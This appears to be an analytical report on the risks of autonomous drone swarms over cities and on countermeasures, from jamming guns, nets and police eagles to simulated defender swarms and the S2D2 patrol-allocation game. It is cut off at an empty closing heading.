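# Autonomous drone swarms over cities: safety risks, security risks and countermeasures

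## What a drone swarm is and how a city defends itself against drones

A drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board, controlled remotely or by its own software. A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust their flight to one another, each acting on what it senses and the data its neighbours send. Engineers are developing swarms for deliveries, surveillance, and search and rescue, and armed forces want them as weapons. Drones are easy to obtain. Townsend-Drake (2024), in *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban Environments*, a report for the Counter Terrorism Preparedness Network, estimated that a reliable drone costs less than £100 and takes minutes to learn to fly. Cities have responded with counter-drone systems, which detect, track, identify or stop drones. Most of these systems deal with one drone at a time, so groups of drones pose a separate problem.

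### Swarms, fleets and mass attacks

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reported that some experts accept two robots as a swarm while others want at least forty. Their own working definition sets no minimum and requires only that the robots coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, a record at the time, but it doesn't meet this definition because an external computer commanded each drone and none made its own decisions. A group like this, in which one computer or operator directs every member, is a centrally coordinated fleet. According to the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, the "swarm robots" that attract the most investment are often warehouse machines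 that are also controlled by a single computer.

A mass drone attack means many drones sent at once, whether or not they coordinate in flight. In January 2018, thirteen crudely built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Some Western media reported this as the first swarm attack, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* more accurately described the drones as a loose formation. Ukraine's strike on Russian air bases in June 2025 involved more than a hundred drones and still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* says a mass launch becomes a swarm when the drones can keep flying without continuous steering and recognise their targets. That threshold seems wrong because a single drone flying alone can meet it, so it measures the autonomy of each aircraft and not whether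 the group will react together.

*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (Bates and Quick, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, which excludes light shows, groups that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one operator. It defines a true swarm as a group of drones that shares one picture of the situation, decides jointly, and can continue after losing any single part. As of August 2025, Bates and Quick had seen no evidence of one anywhere. Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software such a swarm would need, and so may benefit from a definition that rules out nearly everything else on the market.

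Practice in Ukraine falls somewhere in between. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe drones that exchange information in flight while software chooses the one best placed to continue the mission. A human operator confirms the target. Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, so they too have a commercial interest, but The Cipher Brief also relayed a press report of more than a hundred combat uses, with three to eight drones at a time. Drones have therefore flown in coordination in combat, though the groups on record in 2025 were small.

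*Defining the Swarm*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, instead defines a swarm by how the group looks and behaves from outside, whether the coordination is real or only apparent. This has some appeal for a defender, who cannot inspect the software of an approaching group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that without knowing the algorithms it can be hard to tell a swarm from a crowd of unconnected drones. But a definition based on appearance leaves out how the remaining drones will behave when some stop working, which is what the defender most needs to know.

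A centrally coordinated fleet loses its direction if the defender cuts the link to the controlling computer or finds the operator. In a swarm, each drone computes its own course, so the others carry on when one goes down. The drones still have to exchange information, though, and a defender can interfere with that exchange. Drones that simply fly at the same time on pre-programmed routes have neither weakness, but they cannot react to the defence. A centrally coordinated fleet can still be more dangerous than a swarm. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker with enough computing power can gain from coordinating the drones as a whole instead of leaving each to act on what it observes locally.

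The number of drones matters in every case because almost all defensive systems can take out only one target at a time, as Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense. A consumer drone flying at 40 miles an hour, the slow end of its usual range, covers a mile in 90 seconds. A defender who noticed a group one mile out and needed 15 seconds per drone would stop only six, even if nothing else took any time, and a seventh would get through.

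### How the members of a swarm steer

In a swarm without a central controller, every drone repeats the same short loop for as long as it flies. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, divide the loop into four steps:

1. The drone reads its sensors, such as its satellite positioning receiver and motion sensors, to obtain its own position and velocity.
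2. It sends these values to the other members and receives theirs.
3. Its software computes the differences, such as the distance to each neighbour and their relative speed.
4. From those differences and the goals of the flight, it computes its own steering command, independently of the other drones.

The command has to serve three goals: reach the destination, avoid collisions with drones and obstacles, and keep the formation together. Each goal produces a velocity of its own, and the drone flies something close to their weighted sum:

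v = a · v(destination) + b · v(avoidance) + c · v(formation)

The weights a, b and c set how much each goal counts. Say a drone has one neighbour too close on its left, another too far off on its right, and a tower straight ahead. The avoidance term points right, away from the near neighbour, and also away from the tower. The formation term also points right, towards the distant neighbour, and the destination term points straight at the tower. If the weights are wrong, the sum can still point at the tower. Yao and colleagues note that near an obstacle the destination and avoidance goals need more weight than the formation goal, and that designers have to tune this balance carefully. Weights that work over an open field may well work poorly between tall buildings.

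The same loop lets errors spread. Each drone steers by the positions its neighbours report, so an error in one drone's position changes the course of the drones around it, even if their own sensors work perfectly. The effect is the same whether the error comes from a fault or a deliberate false signal.

Drones in a swarm usually exchange information by radio, but they could instead watch the drones beside them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to a school of fish. A leader can make decisions other than steering, such as which drone searches which street, or the drones can settle them by a form of voting or auction. People give orders to the swarm as a whole, for example to search an area, because nobody could fly each drone by hand.

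### Three different risks

A software fault, badly chosen weights or a drone losing track of its position can make drones in a civilian swarm hit each other or a building, without anyone intending harm. The remedy is better engineering and testing.

Outsiders can also disrupt a civilian swarm or take it over. GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash at a drone show in Hong Kong, according to Yao and colleagues. To prevent such interference, the operator has to protect the swarm's signals and messages.

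The remaining risk is that someone uses a swarm as a weapon. The drones then work as their owner intends, so the city has to stop them from outside the swarm.

Countermeasures can interfere with each other. A signal that disrupts a hostile drone can also bring down a lawful swarm within range, and a control link that keeps criminals out tends to keep the police out too. Townsend-Drake expected most incidents with uncooperative drones to come from careless or untrained pilots, and described the threat of terrorist drones in cities as relatively low in 2024, though likely to grow.

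### The four stages of defence

A defender has to detect a drone, track it, identify it and stop it. In war this usually has to happen within minutes, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of American military defences. The study also adds a final check that the drone is out of action.

Detection is often the hardest stage. Radar can follow many objects at long range, but existing military air defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets and easily miss something small, slow and low. Microphones are cheap and pick up the sound of the motors over a short distance. Radio receivers can find a drone by its control signal, and the better ones also locate the pilot, but they can't detect a drone that flies without transmitting. Cameras show what kind of drone it is if the weather is clear and nothing blocks the view.

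Tracking means following the drone's position closely enough to aim at it. Defenders usually combine sensors to do this. A microphone or radio receiver gives the first alert, and a radar or camera then takes over. Identification means deciding whether the object is a drone at all and, if so, whether it is a threat. In November 2019 the White House locked down over a slow-moving blob on a radar screen that may have been a flock of birds.

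For the last stage there are several families of tools:

- Jamming drowns a drone's radio link or satellite positioning signal in noise, so that the drone turns back, comes down or drifts off course.
- Spoofing sends a false signal, such as a false satellite position, that the drone accepts as real.
- Protocol takeover uses the drone's own control link to land it, without jamming the surrounding radio spectrum.
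- Guns, rockets and missiles destroy the drone by direct hits or fragments.
- Nets entangle it.
- An interceptor drone catches, rams or destroys another drone.
- A laser heats one drone until it fails, or blinds its camera.
- A radio-wave weapon is a high-power microwave beam that disables the electronics of several drones at once.

Each countermeasure has limits. Jamming, for example, does little against a drone that needs no radio link. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore argue for layering different tools and adding shelters and screens to protect against drones that get past them. A stadium can put up covers for the same purpose. Police may prefer protocol takeover where it works, because an intact drone is evidence and can lead them to the pilot.

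### What a city changes

Buildings block cameras' line of sight, radar echoes off walls, and traffic noise covers the sound of small motors, so a drone may not be detected until it rounds the last corner. Townsend-Drake warns that equipment that performs well in a desert may not do so in a town, and that suppliers often have no evidence for the performance they claim. The advice is to test each system where it will operate. When the authorities banned drones over central London for the coronation of King Charles, the police had counter-drone equipment in place, but it was a person who spotted a drone by eye.

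A city's sky is also full of aircraft flying legally. On a battlefield, soldiers usually try to bring down an incoming drone before it can attack, but a police officer may have only seconds to decide whether a drone is a threat or is filming a wedding, carrying a parcel or inspecting a roof. The number of flights makes this harder. New York's police log roughly 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to a September 2026 report by the Police Executive Research Forum cited in SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026). Since the city's code forbids most drone take-offs and landings, the figure is a better measure of how busy the sky is than of how dangerous it is. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) observes that manufacturers typically program permanent no-fly zones, such as those around airports, into their drones,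 but that police have few means of enforcing a temporary ban, such as one for a large public event, on a drone that ignores it.

Drones communicate over common radio bands, Wi-Fi, mobile phone networks and satellite links, which people in the city also use. A receiver searching for a drone's signal therefore has to pick it out from among thousands of phones and routers. Jamming can cut off phones along with the drone, as Mutzari and colleagues point out, and may block calls to the emergency services. Radio-wave weapons can also damage electronics that have nothing to do with the attack.

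Finally, drones that a defender stops over a city come down in its streets. The Cipher Brief reported that Pettyjohn expects defenders on home territory to prefer lasers, microwaves and similar tools to gunfire because of explosions and falling debris. These tools avoid stray bullets, but a drone with disabled electronics still falls, and it may still be dangerous on the ground. Townsend-Drake recalls an Islamic State drone that exploded during an examination and killed two Kurdish soldiers, and advises cities to plan for every downed hostile drone as a possible bomb. If a defence brings down thirty drones over a city centre, the police may have thirty places to clear and cordon off, some still crowded.

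## Jamming guns, nets and trained birds: defences built for one drone, from 2015

In the mid-2010s, ordinary air defences did badly against small drones. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019), a market survey from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, describes a simple Russian-made drone that entered Israeli airspace from Syria in July 2016 and survived two Patriot missiles and an attack by a fighter jet. Police forces had no missiles and could not safely have fired them over a town.

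Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found a dozen dedicated counter-drone systems for sale in 2015. Holland Michel counted 537 on sale by the end of 2019, of which 362 could stop a drone and the rest could only detect one. Jamming was by far the most common method, with 259 systems, while 27 used nets. These figures come largely from brochures, press releases and news stories, so they show what companies offered but are a poor guide to what worked. None of the manufacturers Holland Michel approached would give details of how its product had performed in real use. A few police forces also tried training eagles to catch drones.

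### Jamming guns

Many hand-held jammers look like rifles. The operator points the jammer at a drone, and the antenna sends a narrow beam of radio noise toward it. The pilot's commands reach the drone as a faint radio signal, and if the noise on the same frequencies is strong enough, the drone cannot pick out the commands. Many products jam the control link and the satellite positioning signal together.

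A jammed drone's response depends on its software. According to Holland Michel, a drone that loses its control link will usually descend or begin a "return to home", a standard function that flies it back to a stored location and lands it. One that loses satellite positioning will usually hover, land or return home.

Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *SoK*, a review of 120 methods for detecting and disabling drones, cite a study in which drones under GPS jamming drifted, became hard to control and could no longer return home, because the return function relies on GPS. Jamming both the control signal and GPS may be the surest way to take a drone from its pilot, but it can also disable the function that would have flown the drone away from the crowd. A jammer's operator who doesn't know the drone's model can't be sure how it will respond. That uncertainty is tolerable in an open field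 but more dangerous in a street, where a drifting drone is never far from a wall or a window.

Even against a drone that depends on a radio signal, a jammer's operator has to be close. Holland Michel put the range of many jammers at a few hundred metres and found that they need a clear line of sight. Nassi and colleagues put the range of the best jammer on the market at two kilometres and say jammers work without a line of sight. Both could be right, since radio noise passes through or around some obstacles but loses strength on the way. Among concrete buildings, the more cautious estimate is safer for planning.

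Operators also have to find a drone before they can point a jammer at it. *Protection renforcée* (Medeiros, 2019) describes how the French air force protected the ceremonies for the centenary of the 1918 armistice, with jamming teams working alongside radars, missiles, fighter jets and lookouts whose binoculars were linked to the national air operations centre. Few police forces can give a jamming team that much support.

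### Nets

A net works on a drone that has no radio link, because it stops the propellers mechanically. The defender can fire it from the ground or from an interceptor drone, which can also trail the net to snag its target. Using a net takes much better aim than jamming. Holland Michel notes that all physical methods may struggle against drones that move quickly or unpredictably, and that a missed shot may endanger people nearby. During a five-day trial in 2017, defence companies and start-ups tested their products on drones about 200 metres away. The Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization, the US military body that ran the trial, found the drones "very resilient against damage" and concluded that most of the systems needed more work.

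Nassi and colleagues found that a net generally makes a drone fall and crash, and warned that in populated areas the crash can injure people and damage buildings. In their comparison of physical methods, bullets, lasers and missiles make the drone crash, nets make it land or crash, and trained birds make it land.

A rough calculation shows how much the fall matters. The DJI Phantom 4 Pro, a consumer drone in the same review, weighs about 1.4 kilograms. If it fell from 50 metres without air resistance, it would reach

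v = √(2 × 9.8 × 50) ≈ 31 metres per second,

or about 110 kilometres an hour. Air resistance would reduce this, by an amount that depends on how the drone tumbles and whether the net opens out behind it. The larger DJI Matrice 600 Pro weighs 9.5 kilograms, so at the same speed it would hit with nearly seven times the energy.

Parachutes can soften a drone's fall. Nassi and colleagues describe parachutes for popular drone models, some of which open automatically when the drone drops and sound a buzzer to warn people below. The drone's owner has to buy and install them, so police can't count on an intruding drone having one. Some net systems include a parachute that lowers the tangled drone gently. Holland Michel points out that this can fail if the parachute doesn't open properly or the net catches the drone too low, and drones in cities often fly low.

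An interceptor drone that keeps hold of its net avoids most of this, because it can tow the captured drone to an empty place if it can carry the extra weight. However, it can't chase another drone until it has put the first one down. Police also have to handle the captured drone with care, even if it carries no explosives. Its lithium-ion battery may catch fire if the capture damaged it, and rotors that still work can injure whoever picks it up.

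### Police eagles

In early 2015, Dutch police began testing eagles with Guard From Above, a company in The Hague that trains birds of prey. They were also looking into nets and electronic tools. According to IEEE Spectrum, they wanted a way to stop drones in emergencies, such as when one prevents an air ambulance from landing. Eagles were attractive because they catch a drone in their talons and carry it to the ground, so nothing falls on anyone.

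Trainers attached pieces of chicken or turkey to some test drones, so that the birds came to treat drones as prey, according to Space War's *Where eagles dare! Dutch police unveil new arm against drones* (2016), a reprint of an Agence France-Presse report. The World Economic Forum's *When eagles hunt drones* (2016) gives a different explanation, that the eagle sees the drone as another bird of prey entering its territory. Either way, the interception depends on the bird being willing to attack at that moment.

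The police demonstrated their method in September 2016 with a mock state visit. A drone appeared as the pretend head of state got out of her car, and a two-year-old bald eagle called Hunter seized it and landed a few metres away. Hunter also missed several times. Michel Baeten, the police head of operations, said that the heat might have affected the bird and that in training the eagles had brought down drones 80 percent of the time. The police planned to train about 100 officers to work with the birds, which could have gone into service the following summer.

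London's Metropolitan Police also took an interest and sent a senior officer to the Netherlands. The French air force raised four eagles at a base near Mont-de-Marsan and, according to Fortune (2017), hoped to use them against lightweight drones at stadiums, political summits and airports.

The birds' safety was a worry from the start. Guard From Above maintained that the scales on an eagle's talons, which protect it from prey bites, would also protect it from rotors. The Conversation was sceptical, because the carbon fibre blades on many drones are unlike any natural hazard and have seriously injured people. Dutch police worked on a protective glove for the talons. The French military designed leather and Kevlar mittens, but a member of its eagle team still advised against sending the birds after larger drones, according to The Daily Star's *French army grooms eagles to down drones*. Robert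 Muster, a falconer, saw a danger to people too, because an eagle that fails to catch its prey may become frustrated and grab something else, and its talons could pierce a child's skull.

The Dutch police ended their eagle programme in December 2017. They had taken the birds to two public events, in Rotterdam and Brussels, but never used them against a real intruder, according to The Daily Star's *Dutch police ground drone-fighting eagles*. Demand was low, the birds cost more to keep than expected, and they did not always obey their training. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police pension off drone eagles and sniffer rats* (2017) reported doubts about whether they would behave as trained outside a controlled setting. The 80 percent figure therefore has little evidence behind it, because the police gave it while promoting the programme and never had the chance to check it against a drone whose pilot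 was trying to get away.

Geneva's police also tried eagles, with more modest expectations. According to Swissinfo, their spokesperson warned at the outset that an eagle is a wild animal and that results are not predictable. The police ended the project in 2022, after five years. Gizmodo's *Even Anti-Drone Eagles Can’t Escape the 2022 Tech Layoffs* (2022) quotes them as saying that improvements in drones had made it "too uncertain, even dangerous" for the eagles. The Falco Association, which had trained the two golden eagles, regretted the decision and believed the birds were ready, according to World Radio Switzerland. The project cost 100,000 Swiss francs, which is not much for drone defence. In a 2019 Sandia study, 77 of the 123 counter-drone products with known prices cost more than $100,000 each.

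World Radio Switzerland also reported that the Dutch police and the French military were still using birds in 2022. The Dutch had stopped five years earlier, so the report is weak evidence about the French.

The police of Telangana, a state in southern India, were still expanding their squad of trained birds in February 2025. Khan (2025), in *More raptors inducted into Garuda squad of Telangana Police*, reported that they had trained two eagles, a kite and two falcons and were training more chicks. Handlers tie a net to the bird's legs, and the bird traps the drone in the net and carries it to a secluded spot. In theory, this improves on the Dutch method because the talons never have to close on a spinning rotor. An official told Khan that the birds had not yet countered a drone at any event.

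### One operator, one net, one bird

Each of these tools occupies a defender for the whole interception. A launcher needs another net, an interceptor drone has to put down its catch, and an eagle has to return to its handler. This is manageable if the next drone arrives an hour later, but not if several arrive together. Holland Michel points out that a net cannon with five nets can't stop ten drones, even if every shot hits.

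Defenders are short of time as well as ammunition. A consumer drone covers a mile in 90 seconds, and a team in a city may have less time than that. Holland Michel describes a security team that can identify a drone 750 metres from a crowd. At 15 metres per second, a normal speed for a commercial drone, the drone would reach the crowd in 50 seconds. If ten drones arrive together, the team has five seconds for each to decide whether it is hostile, choose a response and carry it out.

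Posting one defender for each drone would solve the timing problem, but some defenders would still miss. If each eagle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n eagles stop n drones is pⁿ. With the Dutch training figure of 0.8, five eagles stop all of five drones about 33 percent of the time, and ten stop all of ten only about 11 percent of the time. On average, two of the ten drones get through. The birds' results are probably not independent, because hot weather that puts off one bird would put off the others too. The average would still be two, but more drones would get through on the worst days. The same arithmetic applies to nets and jammers, using the success rates they achieve in the street.

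A jamming gun could disrupt several drones at once if they flew close together, because its noise affects every receiver in the beam. Holland Michel notes, however, that a directional jammer is ineffective against a group spread more widely than its beam. More operators could cover more directions, but each would need to know where to point, and some tracking equipment can follow only a handful of drones at a time.

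Holland Michel thinks ten people flying ten drones in unison may be as hard to stop as an autonomous group of ten. The tools fail because the drones arrive at the same time, whether or not they are a swarm.

In principle a city could buy enough equipment to counter any number of drones, but the cost would rise quickly. In December 2018, drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport near London for more than 36 hours. Two weeks later the airport announced that it had already spent more than $6 million on counter-drone systems to protect a single fenced site. Townsend-Drake notes that city squares and protests are harder to protect than stadiums and airports, and that a security sweep before an event is out of date as soon as the sweep ends.

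### What jamming does to the rest of a city

Jamming looks like the easiest of the three methods to scale up, because a wider beam would cover more drones and a stronger transmitter would reach them sooner. Both changes would also expose more of the city to radio interference.

Radio signals spread out as they travel, so in open air, doubling a jammer's range takes about four times the power and quadruples the area affected. A jammer that works in every direction out to 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres. In a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, nearly 8,000 people live inside that circle. If the range doubles to one kilometre, the number rises to more than 31,000. Walls would shield some residents and some drones from the signal.

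Nassi and colleagues found that almost every drone under $100 with a live video feed sent its video over Wi-Fi. Jamming such a drone can therefore disrupt nearby home and office networks. Holland Michel notes that a pilot could also control a drone through the mobile phone network, in which case jamming it would be difficult or dangerous because it could also interfere with other people's phones.

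Besides blocking emergency calls, a jammer can interfere with the radios that police, fire crews and ambulances need to coordinate their response to the drones, Holland Michel warns. Jamming satellite positioning is especially dangerous where other users, such as aircraft near an airport, navigate by it. Jamming at the airport itself could also interrupt air traffic control. Many countries prohibit or restrict jammers partly for these reasons.

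More selective equipment reduces the harm. Some jammers block only the frequency that the target is using, and directional antennas keep most of the noise away from the streets behind and beside the operator. In 2019 this technology was only beginning to reach the market, and nobody had certified it as entirely safe. A device that disturbs as little as possible is also poorly suited to stopping many drones that use several frequencies and come from several directions.

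A jammed drone does not always come down where it was jammed. One that flies home may have to cross several streets. A jammer that disrupts ten different models at once could send some home and leave others hovering, landing or drifting, and the operator could not choose how each one responds.

### The ordinary intruder

These tools make much more sense against the drones police usually meet. Holland Michel, like Townsend-Drake, found that most incidents are not malicious. The typical intruder is a single shop-bought drone whose owner hasn't checked the rules or doesn't care about them. It arrives alone, it has a radio link that can be jammed, and its software will often land it or fly it home when the link fails. Even a very large event can produce mostly separate intrusions of this kind. During the 2026 football World Cup, the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone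 zones around venues and seized more than 700 (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*).

Police can often stop a drone flight without touching the drone. At the 2019 Super Bowl, the American football final, a federal team found that it could usually locate the pilot and ask them to stop. Operators in civilian settings often describe bringing a drone down as a last resort, partly because they may target the wrong one. At the same event, the FBI's team came within seconds of acting against a drone that turned out to belong to an authorised film crew. Catching it in a tethered net would have done less harm than making it crash, because the crew would have lost only its shot and perhaps a propeller, and the people below would have been unharmed.

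A tethered net is probably the best first-generation defence against a lone drone above a crowd. It works even if the drone has no radio link to jam, does not interfere with phones or emergency radio, and gives investigators a largely intact aircraft to examine. Towing the drone away takes time, but that hardly matters if no second drone is coming.

The proportion of harmless intruders may fall. Holland Michel expected many of the careless cases to disappear with drone traffic management and electronic identification, which has drones broadcast their identity and location. The remaining pilots would be far fewer but far harder to stop, because they would have both bad intentions and the skill to get past such controls.

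## Defending a city with drones: research from 2018 to 2026

Because jamming guns, nets and eagles work poorly against several drones at once, researchers have also designed groups of cooperating defender drones. These drones can follow an intruder around a corner and don't have to jam anything. Most of the designs exist only as mathematical proofs and computer simulations, though one team flew a small version in 2026.

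### Surrounding one intruder

*Defending against Intrusion of Malicious UAVs with Networked UAV Defense Swarms* (Brust, Danoy and colleagues, 2018) describes a defense for imagined cities with licensed air corridors for delivery drones. When a hostile drone enters a corridor, a swarm of defending drones surrounds it and escorts it out. Each defending drone runs the same software and exchanges messages only with drones within radio range.

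The drones first form a group. A drone without a group flies towards the average position of the drones around it, so they gather in one place. An election procedure then makes one of them the head. The others attach to the head in chains, or branches, and the head lets new drones join only the shortest branches. If the group loses a drone and one branch is then more than one drone longer than another, the head releases the surplus drones, which look for a new place.

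The branches then spread out into a bowl with the head at the bottom and the open side facing the intruder. Each branch covers a quarter of a circle, so the radius r of the bowl depends on the distance d between neighbours and the number m of drones in the longest branch:

r = d / (2 · sin(π / 4m))

With seven drones in the longest branch and 40 units between neighbours, the radius r is about 179 units. During the chase, the head estimates the intruder's next position from its recent ones and steers there. Once the head is closer than r to the intruder, the bowl closes into a sphere and the whole formation moves towards the edge of the zone. The intruder moves with it to avoid a collision. If the intruder gets more than 2r away from the head, the chase starts again.

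Brust and colleagues simulated 20 defending drones escorting one intruder in a cube 500 units wide, and ran each setting 100 times. A longer radio range shortened the mission up to a point. Adding defenders had little effect, because the surplus drones never joined a group. Random wobbling, which stood in for wind, slowed the escort.

The most important result is that the defenders can push the intruder only if it keeps more distance from other drones than they do. In the standard setting, the intruder kept 60 units away from other drones and the defenders kept 40. The escort failed when the defenders' distance rose above 60 or the intruder's fell below 40. One sentence in the paper is worded the opposite way, but the graphs and the stated assumptions support the result given here.

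The simulation also favored the defenders in other ways. They knew where the intruder was from the start, they were slightly faster, and their radio links were reliable. Brust and colleagues describe the swarm as resilient to communication losses, but they mean the way it regroups, and they did not simulate jamming. Using more than two branches made little difference, which is odd because two branches form a single arc that is open on both sides. This is probably because the simulated intruder wasn't looking for gaps.

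### Herding attackers to a safe area

Vishnu Chipade and Dimitra Panagou of the University of Michigan studied how to stop drones heading for a particular place in a city, such as a government building. They argued that shooting or ramming the drones is undesirable where people live, and that defenders could herd them to a safe area instead.

Chipade and Panagou (2019), in *Herding an Adversarial Attacker to a Safe Area for Defending Safety-Critical Infrastructure*, began with a single attacker. The defenders fly in an arc around the attacker, which steers away from each of them, so their separate pushes combine to drive it in one direction. They rotate the arc to turn it. The defenders' software plans a path around buildings, which it treats as rectangles with a safety margin. When the attacker reaches the safe area, the defenders turn the push almost sideways to keep it circling inside.

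Chipade and Panagou proved that the attacker ends up in the safe area and stays there if it keeps moving and the defenders are faster than it and in position before it reaches the protected place. The buildings also have to be far enough apart that only one of them affects the path at any time. Buildings may be spaced that way on a university campus, but probably not in an old city centre. Their simulation had three defenders and six buildings.

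The arc has another weakness, which is that the defenders need a good idea of how strongly the attacker reacts to them. Chipade and Panagou (2019), in *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment*, removed this requirement by closing the formation. The defenders form a complete ring around a group of attackers, and strings between neighbouring defenders act as a fence. The strings could be ropes or any other barrier that drones can't cross. The defence has three phases:

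1. Gathering. When attackers enter the zone that the defenders can sense, the defenders fly to the shortest path between the attackers and the protected place. They wait there in an open semicircle, with a string between each drone and the next.
2. Closing. When the attackers come near, the defenders spread out around them, and the two drones at the ends connect to complete the ring.
3. Herding. The ring moves to the safe area without changing shape. It accelerates more gently than the attackers can, which gives them time to back away from the advancing side.

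The strings are straight, so they cut across the inside of the circle on which the defenders fly. With few defenders, the strings take away a lot of the space that the attackers need. The smallest number of defenders N is therefore

N = π / arccos((a + e) / (R − e)), rounded up,

where a is the radius of the attackers' group, e is the largest positioning error of a defender and R is the radius of the widest ring that fits between the buildings. Suppose the attackers stay within 10 metres of their centre and the defenders' error is at most 1 metre. If R is 16 metres, five defenders are enough. If R is only 13 metres, the defence needs eight. Narrower streets therefore call for more drones, even though the number of attackers is the same.

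Chipade and Panagou proved that the defenders complete the ring in a finite time from almost any starting position, and that a completed ring brings everything inside it to the safe area without hitting a building. The attackers end up inside only if the defenders form their semicircle in time. The proof that defenders avoid collisions assumes they can brake and turn with unlimited force, which no real drone can do. In the simulation, five defenders with limited acceleration successfully herded four attackers, but the two researchers hadn't yet proved anything about that case.

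### Attackers that split up or change height

A single ring works only if the attackers stay together. *Multi-Swarm Herding* (Chipade and Panagou, 2020) covers attackers that split into groups when they detect the defenders. Its defenders gather in a straight line, which blocks more of the path than a semicircle does. If a group of attackers spreads out too far for a ring to enclose, the defenders use a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups by how close together they are and how similarly they are moving.

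The software then divides the defenders among the groups to minimise the total distance they fly. The defenders sent to each group must already be neighbours on the line, so that none has to connect a new string on the way. An exact calculation may be too slow to use in flight with more than about 100 drones, so Chipade and Panagou also developed a quicker one that repeatedly halves the problem and gives almost as good an answer.

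In one simulation, 18 defenders faced 18 attackers. Five attackers broke away while the defenders were still gathering, and the other thirteen split after about two minutes. The defenders formed three rings and took every group to the nearest safe area.

To get this flexibility, Chipade and Panagou assign one defender to every attacker, in case a group breaks up completely, and require the defenders to be faster than the attackers. They left groups of one or two attackers for later work and noted that herding may not be the most efficient defence against them.

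All of these rings are flat, so an attacker could escape by climbing. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces* (Zhang, Chipade and Panagou, 2020) replaces the strings with triangular nets. The defenders gather as a flat wall, bend it into a half-sphere as the attackers approach and then close it into a sphere. To place the drones evenly, the paper draws on the physics problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they all repel each other.

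A sphere takes many more drones than a ring. For example, the formulas in these two papers give seven defenders for a flat ring and at least nineteen for a sphere if the attackers stay within 10 metres of their centre, no barrier can stretch beyond 10 metres, and the defenders make no positioning errors.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how far away the attackers must start for the defenders to be sure of gathering in time. This may be the most useful part of the work for a city, because it shows how early the sensors have to detect a group of drones. The defenders may have little time. The security team in Holland Michel's example had 50 seconds, in which a herding defence would have to launch, reach the attackers' path and connect its barriers.

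### The assumption that attackers shy away

Both the escort and the herding designs depend on attackers that avoid collisions, which Chipade and Panagou call "risk-averse and self-interested". This description reasonably fits a shop-bought drone with obstacle sensors, or any drone whose owner wants it back, but it fits poorly when the attacker expects to lose the drone in a one-way attack. A cheap drone may also have no sensors to detect the defenders.

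Herding with barriers depends less on the attackers' caution than the design of Brust and colleagues does, because a string or net can stop a drone that doesn't turn away. But Chipade and Panagou assume that nothing gets through the strings and that the strings don't hamper the defenders, and they tested neither assumption on real equipment. Herding is also meant to keep drones from falling, but one that flies into the barrier may get tangled and fall, as drones caught in nets often do.

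Herding is therefore better suited to valuable drones and drones flown by careless pilots than to those flown by determined attackers. Careless pilots cause most incidents, but a ring of linked drones is a complicated way to remove a lost hobby drone.

### S2D2: deciding where to post the drones

Herding protects one place, but a city has many and will probably never have enough drones to guard them all. Mutzari and colleagues model where to post drones as a security game, in which a defender commits to a plan for using scarce resources and an attacker responds to it. They call their algorithm S2D2, for Sequential Stackelberg Drone Defense. Stackelberg was an economist who studied markets in which one company moves first and the others react.

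The defender has to choose at random which districts to guard. If a city with two drones always guards the same two of its three districts, anyone who watches for a week will know that the third is unguarded. If it picks two districts at random each day, each district has a drone on two days out of three, and an observer can learn those odds but not which district will be unguarded on a given day.

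Mutzari and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker knows the odds exactly, perhaps from surveillance, a cyberattack or an insider. They argue that it is safer to overestimate the attacker because, although the city may then defend itself less efficiently, the damage will not exceed what the model predicts.

S2D2 models the city as a graph, a set of points with lines between neighbouring points. Each point has one value for the harm a successful attack there does to the city and another for the attacker's gain. The two can differ, because the attacker may care most about infrastructure and the city about casualties. In each time step, a drone moves to a neighbouring point or hovers. The attacking drones have a limited range and payload. The defender learns where an attacking drone is only after its first strike, and can then redirect the defending drones at every step. A defending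 drone that meets an attacking drone destroys it.

A large city has hundreds of thousands of points, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. S2D2 therefore breaks the problem into parts.

It begins by grouping the points into neighbourhoods, which need not follow the official districts. Ideally, the valuable places in a neighbourhood are close together and far from those in other neighbourhoods, so that a drone has no reason to leave the neighbourhood where it started.

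The algorithm then solves a small game in each neighbourhood, with one drone on each side. Because the city can't have a drone in every neighbourhood, S2D2 repeats the calculation for different probabilities λ that a defender is present. For any given pair of plans, the expected loss is

loss(λ) = λ · (loss with a defender) + (1 − λ) · (loss without one).

If a neighbourhood would lose 16 points of value without a defender and 4 with one, and a defender is there a quarter of the time, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 16 = 13 points. The loss doesn't change linearly with λ, because an attacker who expects to meet a defender more often will act differently.

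Finally, S2D2 uses these results to choose the probability of posting a drone in each neighbourhood. The probabilities can add up to no more than the number of defending drones, and the algorithm looks for the combination with the smallest expected loss for the city. Before each deployment, the defender draws the posts at random according to these probabilities.

### What the S2D2 proof requires

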